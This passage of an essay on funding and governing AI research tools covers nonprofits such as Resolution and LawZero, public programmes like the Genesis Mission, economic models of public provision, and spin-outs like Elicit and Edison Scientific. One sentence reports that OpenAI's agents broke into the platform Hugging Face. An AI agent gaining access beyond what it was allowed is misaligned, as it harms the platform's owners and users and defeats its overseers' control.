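In July 2026, about a month after its launch, Resolution won $160 million from Coefficient Giving. Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) quotes the funder's chief executive, Alexander Berger, calling it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet". The grant took Resolution past its fundraising target at the first attempt, but Resolution has no other source of income if Coefficient stops funding it. It hopes to find several once it has results.

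Having several funders does not entirely solve the problem. FAR.AI, another research nonprofit, raised the money described in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) from at least three funders, but Coefficient was again one of the main ones. If many nonprofits share a large donor, a change in that donor's strategy can hurt them all at once.

New donors may soon appear, but their money comes from the AI industry. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Berger expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, which he compares to four or five Gates Foundations. In September 2026, this projection still depended on Anthropic and OpenAI completing their planned stock market listings. Coefficient already supports Redwood Research, one of two outside groups that OpenAI brought in after its agents broke into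 the AI platform Hugging Face. Stan worries that independent scrutiny of the leading AI companies increasingly depends on those companies' valuations. A fall in AI shares would then cut funding for scrutiny, and donors who still held such shares could lose money if the findings were damaging.

Governments can fund nonprofits that build these tools. LawZero, a nonprofit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded in 2025, is developing an AI system to monitor and restrain other AI agents. It secured C$300 million from Canada and Germany in September 2026, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. LawZero chose to be a nonprofit to insulate itself from both market and government pressures. Public money protects it from market pressure but may expose it to government pressure, although two governments are less likely to both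 withdraw their support than a single government would be to withdraw its own.

A nonprofit can also charge its users, as many do. Glaeser and Shleifer cite figures showing that private gifts covered 53.5% of American nonprofits' operating costs in 1964 and only 23.6% in 1993. In their model, however, donations fall by a dollar for every dollar that arrives from elsewhere, because donors expect their gifts to have less effect at an organisation that is already well funded. Studies of government funding generally find a smaller drop. A nonprofit toolmaker that wins a public grant or sells subscriptions should therefore expect its total income to rise by less than the new money.

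### Slow grants

Manifund complained that nonprofits may wait three to twelve months between funding rounds. The best counterexample so far is Resolution, whose grant took six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation, according to its *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. That would be fast even for a start-up raising the same amount from investors.

Few founders could get funding in six weeks, as Resolution did. Its leader, Geoffrey Irving, had been chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute and had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so the funder had a long public record to judge. An unknown team with a good design for a literature assistant has no comparable record. Resolution's funding is evidence that a large donor can move quickly for people it already has reason to trust, but it does not ease the shortage of trusted grant-makers.

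Regranting, in which a funder gives a budget to people in the field and lets them pass it on, might help those unknown teams. Resolution's grant includes a small budget for this. But Ben Stewart of Longview, in his exchange with Carol N and Austin, warned that regranting has often struggled because doing it well takes a lot of time. He guessed that it needs at least a fifth of someone's working time, and the people with the best judgement usually have more valuable things to do. As a result, they usually spend too little of the money.

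### When nobody uses the product

The most serious weakness, which BlueDot raised, is that people on grants can spend years on the wrong problem. In an essay on nonprofit governance, Glaeser argues that nonprofits often come to resemble workers' cooperatives, run largely for the benefit of their most senior staff, because their boards rarely answer to anyone outside. He found significant signs of this in hospitals, museums, universities and churches. In a research nonprofit, the senior staff are scientists, who may prefer building a new model they can publish to making the dull repairs that users need.

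Glaeser also found that all four kinds of organisation still did their basic jobs reasonably well, and thought competition was probably why. A nonprofit toolmaker faces competition too if researchers can easily switch to a company's product, but losing users corrects the nonprofit only if someone notices and cuts its budget. Donors could make part of each grant depend on use. Resolution's grant comes close, since $52 million of the $160 million is conditional, but the conditions concern how well it hires and how much computing it needs. They test whether Resolution can spend the money, so a well-staffed organisation could meet them even if nobody used its results.

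The fixed term of a focused research organisation is a blunter remedy. When the term ends, the team has to find new funding or close, so a tool without users cannot continue indefinitely. Successful tools are harder to provide for. Mathematicians who have spent years writing proofs in Lean will need someone to maintain it long after the original funding runs out, and donors are usually keener to fund new projects than upkeep.

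## The case for building them in a public institution

A government can use taxes to pay for a tool and decades of upkeep, without waiting for a customer or donor. Economists have argued that it sometimes should, mainly because companies invest too little in knowledge that benefits everyone, and contractors have reason to skimp on any quality their contract does not describe.

### Why companies underinvest in knowledge

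*The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research* (1959), by the economist Richard Nelson, explains why companies turn down research projects that would be worthwhile for society. A company pays the full cost of a discovery but captures only part of its value, because others use the discovery in products the company does not make. Nelson thought this mattered most for basic research, whose uses are hard to predict and may be decades away.

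Suppose a research tool costs $20 million to build and would save scientists $100 million worth of work. If its maker can collect only 15% of that value in subscriptions, it takes in $15 million and loses $5 million. In general, a tool is worth building if its value V exceeds its cost C, but a company that captures a share s of the value will build it only if sV exceeds C.

Kenneth Arrow identified further obstacles in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). Research is risky, and insurance against failure would weaken the incentive to succeed. Knowledge is also hard to sell, because a buyer cannot judge it before seeing it and has little reason to pay afterwards. If a company does manage to charge for knowledge, any price shuts out some people who would have benefited, even though letting them use it would cost almost nothing.

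This last point fits some research tools better than others. Another laboratory can download a dataset or a set of model weights at almost no cost, but each run of an AI scientist such as Kosmos uses hours of computing that someone has to pay for. The case for free public provision is therefore strongest for shared components that other toolmakers build on, such as a literature index.

Spillovers can also be harmful. A company that spends $20 million on a tool and earns $25 million has made a good investment even if the tool's users do $200 million of damage to strangers. Nelson's reasoning thus implies that companies will build too few tools with widespread benefits and too many with widespread harms.

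Arrow concluded that research needs funding from the government or another body not governed by profit and loss. This does not require the government to build anything, because the funder could give the money to a company or a nonprofit. The argument for having public employees build the tool depends on what a contractor would do with the money.

### Safeguards as unwritten quality

Oliver Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny studied that question in *The Proper Scope of Government* (1997), using prisons as their main example. A government can specify the size of cells in a contract, but it cannot fully specify how guards should treat prisoners during a disturbance. A contractor that hires cheaper, less experienced guards keeps the savings without breaking the contract.

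In their model, a manager can work on two kinds of change, neither of which the contract can specify in advance. Effort e on cutting costs saves c(e) but lowers quality by b(e). Effort i on improving quality adds β(i). A contractor controls the facility, so it can cut costs without permission and keep the whole saving. It has to negotiate a higher price for an improvement, and the model assumes it gets half the gain. A public employee needs approval for either change. Her share of the net gain is λ/2, where λ is the fraction of the gain that the government would lose without her.

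| | Effort on cutting costs | Effort on improving quality |
|---|---|---|
| **Best for society** | c′(e) − b′(e) = 1 | β′(i) = 1 |
| **Contractor** | c′(e) = 1 | β′(i)/2 = 1 |
| **Public employee** | (λ/2)[c′(e) − b′(e)] = 1 | (λ/2)β′(i) = 1 |

A private contractor ignores the harm done by cutting costs, so it cuts them too much. A government employee takes that harm into account, because the government will not approve a cut that does more harm than good, but she has little reason to look for savings or improvements.

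A government buying a research tool can easily specify in the contract how fast it must run or how many papers it must search. Much of what makes a safeguard work is harder to specify, such as how persistently staff try to break their own filter or how carefully they vet a customer whose documents look genuine. A contractor can save money by replacing three biosecurity specialists with an automated check, and the government may not notice until someone misuses the tool.

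The next table gives an example with c(e) = 20√e, β(i) = 20√i and λ = 0.5. The figures are net benefits to society in millions of dollars.

| Situation | Contractor | Public employee |
|---|---|---|
| Each dollar saved does 20 cents of harm | 135 | 72 |
| Each dollar saved does 80 cents of harm | 15 | 46 |
| 80 cents of harm, but improvements could bring three times the gain | 165 | 133 |
| 80 cents of harm, but an enforceable standard makes the contractor pay for it | 79 | 46 |

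A tool for classifying galaxies probably belongs in the first row, so the contractor should build it. A system that plans experiments on pathogens may belong in the second, where public provision is better. But attackers keep finding new ways around filters, so developers may have to keep inventing safeguards, and public employees have weak incentives to do that. A contractor is also a better choice if the government can test safeguards well enough to enforce a standard, because the contract could then specify them.

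The model also assumes that the government wants the quality that a contract leaves unwritten. If a ministry sees safeguards as an obstacle, employing the engineers directly will not protect those safeguards.

### What the United States is building

Companies are building much of the Genesis Mission, the US programme to apply AI to science. *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), the executive order that founded it, directs the Department of Energy to combine supercomputers, scientific data, AI agents and robotic laboratories in one platform. The aim is to double the productivity of American science within a decade.

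The headline total for Genesis is more than $5 billion, but that funding is not assured. According to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funking*, both houses of Congress rejected a request for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office. A Senate draft would provide about $467.8 million for Genesis work across three offices. In late November 2026, the department was operating at the previous year's funding levels under a temporary measure due to expire on 11 December. Companies have promised another $2.5 billion, mostly in computing, model access and other in-kind help.

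The department's supercomputers can together perform more than 4 × 10²¹ low-precision operations a second on about 230 megawatts of power, according to *Genesis Mission* (Myshatyn, 2026). This is ample for running and adapting large models, but training the most advanced ones is harder. In 2024 the Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield estimated that the largest feasible training run in 2030 would need about 5 gigawatts, more than 20 times the power these supercomputers use.

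The department chose the company Arcee AI to build its first open-weight science model, Genesis-Science-1. Arcee AI (2026) announced that it would secure the computing power, train the model, build the software that controls what the model can do, and conduct the evaluation and release. Scientists at the national laboratories will supply data, design evaluations and check the results, and people will approve decisions about safety, security and publication. The government therefore keeps some control over the aspects of quality that a contract leaves unwritten, but a contractor does much of the work on them.

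Once the weights are public, neither Arcee nor the government can control every copy. The Department of Energy leaves permissions, audit logs and other restrictions to whichever institution runs the model. A university with a good security team may set these up well, but a malicious user can leave them out.

Elsewhere the government is only a customer or user of private companies' systems. Google Cloud describes a programme that gives all 17 national laboratories access to AI co-scientist, a Google DeepMind system for developing hypotheses. OpenAI has also deployed models at the laboratories. Reflection AI supplies an open model base, and its chief executive told Axios (*Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission*, 2026) that scientific discovery cannot be done on a closed model. He has an obvious interest in saying so, and the laboratories' experience suggests otherwise. MeriTalk's *Oak Ridge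 National Laboratory Explores How AI Can Accelerate Scientific Discovery* reports that researchers connected Google's AlphaEvolve to the Frontier supercomputer to improve scientific software. One of them said work that could take months or even years took something like days, although experts still had to test the code.

The July 2026 demonstration of the Energy Department's Genesis Mission platform promised that users could pick a model and start work with "No waiting on procurement". FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* reports that the video was pre-recorded and played after several delays. In October, only approved teams from the first phase of Genesis grants still had access, according to *Model Access Gateway (MAG)*, a guide from the department's American Science Cloud (AmSC). Those teams could chat with models and build basic agents, but more advanced agent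 workflows were not ready.

The programme has delivered grants faster than tools. By October it had selected 297 projects, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). It had received more than 5,000 proposals, so it funded roughly 6%. The national laboratories have also released Genesis Agent Skills, a free collection of instructions and workflows that help AI coding tools with scientific tasks. The collection covers safety evaluation and data governance, among other subjects, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOE Releases Genesis Agent Skills for AI-Driven Research* (2026). It is close to Nelson's ideal of a useful public good, since anyone can adapt it and its makers earn nothing from it.

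Inventions from the grants may spread less freely. MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS* says that teams typically keep ownership and the government receives rights to use the results. Ownership gives companies a reason to join, but it also lets them charge the public for discoveries that taxes helped fund.

### Britain and the European Union

The UK and EU programmes are smaller. The UK government published its AI for Science strategy in November 2025, and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds high-risk research, pays teams to develop AI scientists. In November 2025 the European Commission launched the Resource for AI Science in Europe (RAISE), a virtual institute that pools money, data, computing and researchers from different countries.

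| | UK AI for Science strategy | ARIA's AI Scientist programme | EU's RAISE |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Budget** | Up to £137 million | About £6 million for 12 projects | €107 million for the pilot, with a further €600 million planned for access to computing |
| **Computing power** | National machines, including Isambard-AI in Bristol, which has 5,448 Nvidia chips | No shared supercomputer of its own | Shared European supercomputers and planned AI "gigafactories" |
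| **Who builds the models?** | Universities, public laboratories and companies | Universities and companies | Mainly universities and research institutes, through grants |
| **Who may use them?** | UK researchers, through applications for computing time and project access | At first, the funded teams | European researchers, through funded projects and computing access |
| **What came first?** | A national computing service, open since 2025 | Nine-month trials, from early 2026 | Networks, training and calls for proposals |

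ARIA chose its 12 projects from 245 proposals and gave each about £500,000 for nine months. One grant went to Lila Sciences, an American company, and others went to university groups. Grants this small and short let a public funder compare several designs before committing to any, but nine months is too short to show whether a tool will last. The UK also uses private systems. In December 2025 Google DeepMind agreed to give British scientists priority access to several of its science tools, including AI co-scientist, and to open an automated materials laboratory in the country.

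Neither the UK strategy nor RAISE sets up a single state laboratory to build research tools for everyone. Together with Genesis, they provide much better evidence about governments as funders and suppliers of computing than about public employees building the tools themselves.

### Engelbart's Augmentation Research Center

The main precedent is equally mixed. In 1962 Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, a nonprofit in California, wrote a report for the US Air Force on using computers to help people solve complex problems. The Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), NASA and the Air Force then funded his Augmentation Research Center.

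Engelbart's team built the oN-Line System, or NLS, for its own daily work. Users could write and reorganise documents, link one passage to another, and edit a shared text from different places. In a 90-minute demonstration in San Francisco in 1968, Engelbart showed these features along with the mouse and video conferencing. A private investor in the early 1960s would have waited decades for most of the profits to appear, and nearly all of them would have gone to other companies. The institute later licensed the mouse to Apple for about $40,000.

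Public funding gave Engelbart time, but the funding did not last. From 1969 the Mansfield Amendment required Pentagon research to relate directly to a military purpose, and ARPA's interest in his work declined during the 1970s. NLS was also hard to learn, and several of his researchers left for Xerox's new laboratory in Palo Alto. In 1977 the institute sold the system to Tymshare, which rented out computer time. Tymshare renamed it Augment and marketed it for office work, while Engelbart's wider research programme dwindled.

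The centre's history supports Nelson's argument, since the centre's ideas were worth far more to the world than to any organisation that owned them. It also shows that a state can abandon a research tool when government priorities change. Having a nonprofit host did not prevent this, because the centre depended on a few government sponsors, much as Resolution now depends on Coefficient Giving.

### Public AI and a "CERN for AI"

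Some researchers want governments to do more than give grants. *An Alternative to Regulation* (Vincent, Bau and colleagues, 2023) defines public AI as publicly accessible models that governments or other public bodies fund, provide and govern. It could be a national agency, a basic service that competes with private ones, or a group of library-like organisations that help people use different models.

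Proponents argue that building and running a model would teach a government things that help it regulate private ones, such as which safety tests work. Governments have also brought companies, universities and agencies together for a common project before, as in the Human Genome Project. Researchers could study the internals of a public model, which they often cannot do with a company's. Citizens could influence the public model's rules through hearings or votes, whereas companies can ignore the public comments they invite.

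Vincent and colleagues concede that a public model much worse than private alternatives will attract few users, that a public body could face legal claims over its model's output, and that transparency sometimes conflicts with safety. To address misuse, they emphasize governing how a system is built more than monitoring its users. This works when a builder can leave out the risky data, as the Arc Institute did with data on viruses that infect humans, but it is less useful for a general literature assistant.

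The most ambitious proposals take CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, as their model. Several states would share the cost of computers that none wanted to buy alone. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a related partnership in which the United States, its allies and companies would train the most advanced models together at facilities with strict security. Belfield expects such a project to be more legitimate and less prone to misuse than one controlled by a large technology company or a single state.

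His case depends on the assumption that progress will continue to require ever more computing. If it does, few companies and almost no universities will be able to afford the largest training runs. But many research tools, such as the literature assistant Munin, do not need training runs that large. A joint project of this size therefore makes sense for the general models underneath the tools, but much less for the tools themselves.

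A shared model could also make science less varied. Jimenez and colleagues warn that research methods become more alike when many groups query the same models. The Genesis gateway reduces this risk by offering a choice of models. Reducing it is a reason for a public platform to buy from several suppliers, even if it also builds its own models.

### Delay, pay and political direction

Public purchasing rules exist to prevent favouritism and waste, but an AI model can become outdated before a department has finished buying it. A gateway that negotiates access once for many laboratories is a sensible remedy. Budgets cause a longer delay. Genesis's director, Darío Gil, calls it a decade-long endeavour, but Congress decides its funding each year. A team that does not know next year's budget will hesitate to hire the maintainers on whom a tool's safeguards depend.

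Pay is a problem too. The main US civil service scale stops just below $200,000 a year, far less than an experienced researcher can earn at a leading AI company. The national laboratories partly avoid this limit because outside organisations operate nearly all of them and employ their staff. They still cannot offer shares in a growing company, but they can offer unusual equipment and problems. *Picking the right challenges for Genesis Mission*, from the Washington think tank IFP, advises the department to be selective about which parts of the platform it develops. A laboratory's advantage is its data and instruments, so it makes little sense for it to compete for engineers to build another general chatbot.

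Politicians influence which research the tools serve. Under the executive order, the energy secretary must update the list of national challenges every year, partly to reflect the administration's priorities, and participating agencies must then use the platform for research on those challenges. Elected governments have a better claim to choose public priorities than donors or investors. But a scientist in an unfavoured field may lose access after an election, and new programmes may take money from old ones. In *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026), Gil rejected reports that his office was diverting research funds to Genesis.

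### The state's own dangerous uses

A public institution has some advantages in controlling misuse by outsiders. The government can check users against records that companies are not allowed to see, and it already runs facilities for classified work. The Genesis order calls for strict vetting of users and compliance with export controls.

The state's own uses are harder to control. The order compares the mission with the Manhattan Project and names national security among its aims. In February 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) announced 26 challenges in discovery science, energy and national security. The Department of Energy (2026) lists among its consortium's members five sites of the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons. Other members include RTX, which makes missiles, and Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to armies and police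 forces.

Military involvement does not make a research tool harmful, and some of this work may prevent attacks. But software that extracts claims from thousands of papers and flags contradictions could do the same with thousands of private messages. A company can refuse a government request to use its software this way, as Anthropic did in its dispute with the Pentagon, while a department's own laboratory cannot easily refuse its minister. Governments can also use classification and secrecy orders to hide what they are doing.

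In Hart, Shleifer and Vishny's model, the government blocks cost cuts that do more harm than good because it bears the loss of quality. But if the people at risk are foreigners, or citizens whom the police want to watch, the government may not count their loss at all, which weakens the model's case for public provision.

The states that founded CERN agreed in its convention that the laboratory would have no concern with work for military requirements, and a public toolmaker could adopt the same rule. The same article requires CERN to publish its results or make them generally available. That suits particle physics, but a maker of dual-use research tools would need an exception for dangerous results, and someone outside the government to check how it used that exception.

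## Starting as a nonprofit and moving to a company

A nonprofit can sell the software it builds to a new company, license it, or let some of its staff leave to develop it elsewhere. Ought and FutureHouse moved research tools into companies. Coordinal Research raised donations for a planned nonprofit and then became a company. EvolutionaryScale, which makes AI models of proteins, moved in the opposite direction, from company to nonprofit.

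### Ought and Elicit

In August 2022 Ought had ten staff, and about 10,000 people used Elicit each month. Ought was also using Elicit to test whether AI systems could do complicated reasoning in small steps that a person can check, with literature reviews as the test case. Serving users and running this experiment sometimes conflicted. Switching to a larger model might fix a problem for users without teaching Ought anything about checkable reasoning, and an impressive experiment might be useless to a working scientist. Ought expected that it would "have a harder time making good choices here if we were a for-profit".

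Ought's co-founder, posting as stuhlmueller, wrote that the nonprofit would pursue commercial success only as far as it served the mission, and would favour more altruistic people when deciding whom to work with and give access to. To bring in income, Ought was trying out donations from individual users, and it might later sell an API that would let research organisations run Elicit on their own documents.

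In 2023 Ought sold Elicit's intellectual property to a new public benefit corporation, and most of the staff moved there. Owain Evans, Paul Christiano and Owen Cotton-Barratt, three directors with no conflicting interest in the new company, made the decision with advice from nonprofit lawyers and an independent valuation. Ought holds shares in the company. Ought's board said that a company could raise the money to expand Elicit, and that the shares made the sale financially prudent for the nonprofit too. The board did not return to the earlier worry about choosing between users and research.

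The new company raised $9 million in its first round, led by the venture fund Fifty Years. The individual investors included Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, and Thomas Ebeling, a former chief executive of the drug company Novartis. A second round brought in $22 million at a valuation of $100 million.

Elicit's user growth did not closely follow its funding. When it announced its change of form, Elicit had more than 200,000 monthly users, about twenty times as many as in August 2022. By its second funding round it had 400,000. The fastest growth therefore came before the investors' money, while Elicit still belonged to a nonprofit and public interest in language models was rising quickly. That money may well have been necessary to serve those users and improve the product.

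By October 2026 Elicit was advertising that more than five million researchers trusted it. This figure is not a monthly count, so it cannot be added to the earlier monthly series. The product has grown beyond literature reviews. A research agent released in August 2026 combines papers with public data and a customer's internal documents, and produces reports, calculations and bioinformatics analyses. The API that Ought considered in 2022 now connects Elicit to other companies' AI agents. Elicit lists seven industries, including academia, pharmaceuticals and consumer goods, which fits the plan it gave investors to expand beyond academic research.

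Elicit is an established specialist, but it also has strong competitors. In July 2026 it reported that its search found more of the papers biomedical experts rely on than five rival systems did, but it ran that comparison itself. Elsevier, a publisher that owns much of the literature, launched a rival assistant, LeapSpace, in January 2026. According to R&D World's *Elsevier expands LeapSpace with writing coach and Claim Radar* (2026), LeapSpace draws on more than 20 million full-text articles and books, and Elsevier reports several hundred thousand monthly users for the line of tools behind it.

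Elicit still serves some of the original purpose, since it supports its claims with citations to individual sentences. The nonprofit, Ought, is nearly dormant. Its board expected minimal operations for several years and said Ought might resume work if Elicit returned profits to its investors. Whether anyone continues Ought's research for its own sake now depends largely on how well the company does.

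### FutureHouse and Edison Scientific

FutureHouse opened in San Francisco in November 2023 with money from Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and a ten-year plan to build an AI scientist for biology. In *Announcing FutureHouse*, Rodriques (2023) gave two reasons for making it a nonprofit. As a nonprofit, it could pursue its long-term mission even if that led away from "shorter-term, value-generating targets like drugs or industrial catalysts". It also had what he called a unique ability to put responsible use first, so that its systems would speed up science without helping people who meant harm.

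The change came after two years. FutureHouse released its tools on a public platform in May 2025, and users soon asked for higher limits than it could support. Senior executives at six of the ten largest drug companies also contacted it. Rodriques and White (2025), in *Announcing Edison Scientific*, argued that building a product, taking payments and supporting customers would be the wrong use of philanthropic money. They said investors could fund that work and supply much more capital, much faster, while donations continued to pay for basic research that nobody else would support.

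Unlike Ought, FutureHouse kept operating. Part of its team moved to Edison Scientific, and the rest stayed to work on AI scientists for fundamental biology. Sam Rodriques and Andrew White planned to run both organisations "for the time being". They promised a generous free tier and planned to charge people who need higher limits or extra features, but did not define "generous" or say how long the offer would last.

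Six weeks later Edison announced that it had raised $70 million. SiliconANGLE's *Edison Scientific raises $70M to build autonomous AI scientists for research* (2025) names Triatomic Capital and Spark Capital among the lead investors. Spark had also co-led Elicit's $22 million round. In May 2026 the drug company Incyte agreed to use Kosmos across its research and development. Fierce Biotech's *Incyte inks deal with Edison Scientific to train AI through drug discovery* reports that Incyte's head of research hoped the company's data would help train the system.

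Under a larger deal, Pfizer will use Kosmos across its research pipeline, and Edison's scientists and engineers will join Pfizer's teams. When it announced the deal, Edison Scientific described itself as a maker of AI agents "that make medicines for humanity". In 2023 Rodriques had used drugs as an example of the short-term targets that a nonprofit was free to pass over. New medicines would greatly benefit the public, so the change of direction is not necessarily a loss, but it happened quickly and followed the customers who could pay the most.

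The effect on other users is harder to judge. Edison told Pfizer that it would gain a "compounding and proprietary intelligence advantage" as Kosmos learned from its data. If those improvements stay with Pfizer, a university biologist on the free tier will have a weaker tool, and the gap will grow with each experiment. In their launch announcement, Rodriques and White promised controls on conflicts of interest but did not mention misuse. An announcement is weak evidence of what a company does in practice, but the founders had presented the nonprofit form as a safeguard and did not explain what would replace it.

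### Coordinal Research

Coordinal was much smaller. Ronak Mehta and Jacques Thibodeau wanted to automate AI safety research and asked for donations on Manifund. Their software would take a research plan, look up background, write and run the code, assess the results and draft a report, for about $100 of computing per project. They feared that such tools were already speeding up work on more capable AI while safety researchers fell behind.

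To limit misuse, Coordinal Research intended to keep its core software private and give access only to vetted alignment researchers, while publishing the papers, benchmarks and code that the software produced. It also planned to write safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. A company could have adopted the same policy but would have given up nearly every paying customer.

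The founders first applied as a company for a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on AI risk. The fund rejected the application because it does not fund for-profits, but by then the founders were already planning a nonprofit instead. In 2025 they switched back to a company because they expected too little charitable money to be available in time.

By then donors had given $125,062 through Manifund, including one gift of $85,000. Mehta told them that Coordinal had signed an "MFN SAFE" for the full amount. The holder of a SAFE pays now and usually receives shares when the company next sells some at an agreed price. MFN stands for "most favoured nation" and means that the holder can claim any better terms the company later gives to another SAFE investor. If someone buys Coordinal or it lists on a stock exchange, Manifund will divide its proceeds among the donors in proportion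 to their gifts, so the largest donor would get about 68%.

The donors therefore gained a chance of getting money back, which an ordinary gift would not have given them. A SAFE normally carries no vote, so they gained no power to enforce the original plan for vetted access. Mehta promised to adopt PBC status over the following months to protect the mission, but that status alone does not limit who may use a product.

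The founders parted in October 2025, and by early 2026 the company was winding down after a last effort to release its app. One co-founder later wrote that the hard parts of the problem had been very difficult to pursue in a for-profit, and that he was considering a nonprofit again. One short-lived start-up is poor evidence about legal forms, especially when its founders separated. But its reason for avoiding the nonprofit form looked weaker after July 2026, when Resolution won its $160 million grant for a nonprofit that would automate much the same kind of research, although Resolution's leader had a far longer record to show donors.

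### EvolutionaryScale and Biohub

The day after FutureHouse announced its company, EvolutionaryScale announced that it was joining a nonprofit. EvolutionaryScale was a public benefit corporation known for ESM, a family of language models trained on protein sequences. The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, the philanthropy of Priscilla Chan and Mark Zuckerberg, bought the company for an undisclosed sum, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg and Chan bet AI can cure all disease* (2025). EvolutionaryScale's 50 employees joined Biohub, a nonprofit medical research organisation that the couple fund, and its co-founder Alex Rives became Biohub's head of science.

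Biohub (2025) offered the team much of what companies usually seek from investors. It planned to increase its computing power tenfold, to 10,000 specialised AI chips by 2028, and it had its own laboratories and large collections of data on individual cells. It also promised to share datasets and models freely. Chan said they were deliberately not choosing one disease because they wanted to make every scientist better. A company would find it hard to charge for that benefit.

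The first results arrived within about seven months. Rosetta Commons' *Biohub releases open source models that utilize evolution* (2026) describes new open-source ESM models, one of which designed proteins that bind tightly to five disease targets in cancer and immunology. Laboratory tests confirmed the binding. Biohub also used the models to build an atlas of 6.8 billion protein sequences and 1.1 billion predicted structures. These results show that the move gave outside scientists more to build on, but not that a nonprofit works faster, because much of the research must have begun in the company.

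Few toolmakers can follow this route, because it requires a donor rich enough to buy a company and pay for its computing. It also ties the work to that donor's interests. While the couple moved their philanthropy towards biology and AI, a free school Chan had opened in California was due to close in 2026.

### When a handover makes sense

*Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation* (Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein, 2008) models when a project should move from a university to a company. The answer depends on who decides what a scientist works on each day, rather than on the usual argument that companies cannot capture the full value of knowledge.

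Scientists like to choose their own problems, and many will accept lower pay for that freedom. A university can credibly promise it, partly because its administrators do not profit from directing the work. A company cannot credibly make the same promise because, after hiring scientists, its owner will always want to put them on the most profitable task. The company therefore pays more, but all of their effort goes to the work it chooses. Aghion and colleagues cite Scott Stern's 2004 study of biologists with several job offers, which suggests that the pay difference is about 20–30% of salary.

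Suppose a project has no value until it passes several stages. At each stage, a researcher on the useful path succeeds with probability p. A company makes sure its researcher stays on that path, while a researcher who is free to choose takes it with probability α. If success leads to something worth Π, the stage is worth pΠ minus the company wage if a company runs it, and αpΠ minus the outside wage otherwise.

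Suppose, for illustration, that the finished product is worth 100, p is 0.5, and a free researcher takes the useful path 60% of the time. Suppose also that wages are 12 in a company and 4 outside.

| Stage | Value in a company | Value outside |
|---|---|---|
| Last stage | 0.5 × 100 − 12 = 38 | 0.6 × 0.5 × 100 − 4 = 26 |
| The stage before, if a company does the last one | 0.5 × 38 − 12 = 7 | 0.6 × 0.5 × 38 − 4 = 7.4 |

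Giving researchers freedom lowers the chance of success from 50% to 30% at both stages but saves 8 in wages. At the last stage, success is worth 100, so freedom reduces the expected payoff by 20, which is more than the wage saving. At the earlier stage, success is worth only 38, so the reduction is 7.6, slightly less than the wage saving. The project should therefore start outside a company and move into one for the last stage.

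With these numbers, a nonprofit that refuses to hand over a nearly finished product loses more value than a founder who starts a company too soon. Doing both stages in a company is worth 7, close to the best result, while doing both outside is worth only 3.8. If demand raises the value of the finished product above 104, the company should do both stages. That resembles FutureHouse's explanation, since interest from drug companies raised the likely value of its tools and made an earlier move more attractive.

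In a longer project, moving to a company too early can reduce the chance of success much more. Aghion and colleagues work through an example with eight stages, in which each employer also decides how many scientists to hire. The best plan keeps the first three stages in a university and has a 7.8% chance of producing the product. If the university sells as soon as any company will pay, after only one stage, the chance falls to 4.4%, because the company can afford only about two scientists for the second stage when wages are high and the reward is far off. A nonprofit short of money might also accept the first offer and move too early.

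Letting researchers choose their own projects is also useful because some of their detours begin new lines of research. In the two-stage example, if an average detour were worth more than 30, even the last stage would belong outside the company. Companies tend to ignore such opportunities. Aghion and colleagues cite a study by Kaplan, Sensoy and Strömberg in which only one of 49 venture-backed companies changed its core business. *The Public and Private Sectors in the Process of Innovation*, a later paper on mouse genetics by Aghion, Dewatripont and colleagues, predicted that company researchers would concentrate on late-stage projects that lead to patents, while academics would pursue longer lines of research.

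By this reasoning, FutureHouse divided its work better than Ought did. FutureHouse moved the product that customers wanted into a company and kept a nonprofit team on longer-term biology. Ought moved nearly everyone into its company, leaving no separate group to study the questions about checkable reasoning that a company would have little reason to pursue.

EvolutionaryScale is harder to fit into the model. In the basic version, it is never best for a university to take over from a company. When Aghion and colleagues add detours, they assume a company cannot sell an unwanted early-stage idea back to academia for anything near its value. A philanthropist who buys the whole company removes that obstacle. The move makes sense if ESM is more an early stage of many other people's projects than a late stage of one product.

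The model fits these organisations imperfectly. FutureHouse and Ought were nonprofits with managers and firm goals, and their staff did not have a professor's freedom, so they probably had less of the advantage that universities have in the model. The model also values a project by what the finished product is worth, which a toolmaker deciding when to sell will tend to judge by the market price. That price includes the drug company's gains but not harm to strangers, so a dual-use tool can look ready for a company before anyone has worked out how to control it.

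### Fair price, self-dealing and later versions

A nonprofit that transfers a product has to get fair value for it, because the product is held for its charitable purpose. Under US tax law, a founder or other insider who buys a public charity's software for less than it is worth owes a tax of 25% of the difference, and another 200% if she does not correct the underpayment in time. The law presumes that a price is fair if people without a conflict of interest approve it, rely on suitable evidence of value and record their reasons. Ought's independent directors and outside valuation fit that procedure well.

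A young research tool is still difficult to value. In an invented example, a nonprofit gives up software worth $4 million for 20% of a new company. The company then sells a fifth of itself to new investors in each of two funding rounds, which reduces the nonprofit's share to 12.8%. If the company is then worth $100 million, that share is worth $12.8 million on paper. Unlike cash, shares protect the nonprofit from selling too cheaply, but they may end up worth nothing, and venture investors usually have the right to get their money back first. Ought's board published neither the price nor the size of its stake, so outsiders cannot evaluate the deal. OpenAI's restructuring raised the same valuation problem on a much larger scale.

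Holding shares also gives the nonprofit a conflict of interest. It may need to criticise the company for weakening a safeguard, but criticism could reduce the value of the shares, its main asset. Ought's hopes of resuming work, for example, depend on Elicit's profits.

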